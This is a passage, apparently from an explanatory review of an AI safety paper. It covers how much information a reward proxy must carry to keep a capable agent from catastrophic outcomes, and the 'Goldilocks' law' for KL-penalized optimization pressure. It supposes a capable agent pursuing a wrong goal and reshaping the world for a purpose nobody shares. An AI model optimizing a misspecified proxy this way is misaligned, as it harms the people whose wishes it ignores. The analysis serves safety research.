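- **No knowledge.** A policy chosen without any information about the world or the designer's wishes does little good or harm. A robot with an untrained network probably just falls over.
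- **The wrong goal.** A highly capable agent that maximizes a random reward rearranges the world for a purpose that nobody shares. The paper assumes that this is much worse.

A result counts as catastrophic if its value is below a safety threshold T somewhere between the two. Let ε be the value of pursuing a random goal, plus half its standard deviation. Let p be the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over the ways the world might be, for the outcome where this chance is highest. To keep the expected result at T or above, the proxy must carry at least

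(1/p) × [ T log(T/ε) + (1 − T) log((1 − T)/(1 − ε)) ]

bits of information about what the designer wants, with logarithms to base 2. The bracket grows with the number of bits needed to point to one safe outcome. The factor 1/p arises because that outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the designer has to supply alternatives, and on average it takes about 1/p of them to reach one that the agent can achieve.

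The paper suggests that describing one outcome for the coding agent, with all its future prompts and logs, might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of alternatives. Other guesses give much smaller totals. For example, with T = 0.5, ε = 0.001 and p of one in a billion, the formula gives about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. So the theorem doesn't by itself show that a safe proxy is infeasible. That depends on how rare safe outcomes are and how hard each is to achieve, and nobody has measured either.

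The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so the agent can't learn about one from another. But someone who dislikes one blackout dislikes nearly all of them, and a learned reward model depends on such patterns in human preferences. A second theorem allows known groups of outcomes, where all outcomes in a group have the same value, but it still assumes that the groups are independent of each other. The paper argues that p would often be about as small for a group as for a single outcome, and leaves more realistic forms of generalization to later work.

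Its other main result is more hopeful. Suppose that the agent starts from the best policies available without any knowledge and maximizes

λ E[U] − KL

where λ is the optimization pressure. This is the KL-penalized objective again, with λ = 1/β. The paper proves that however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy with no more than that many bits, together with some λ above zero, gives a better expected result than no knowledge. The only condition is that some of the starting policies may turn out better than others. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law, since too little pressure achieves nothing and too much can be catastrophic.

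Limited capability can thus make a poor proxy useful, but the theorem doesn't show that this holds for every poor proxy, how large the gain is, or how to find λ. A weak optimizer also achieves little of what a capable one could with a better objective. The paper therefore suggests letting the agent keep learning what people want while it works, by asking about outcomes it is unsure of and taking corrections from people who watch it act. Its theorems assume a fixed proxy, so they don't show how much safer that would be.
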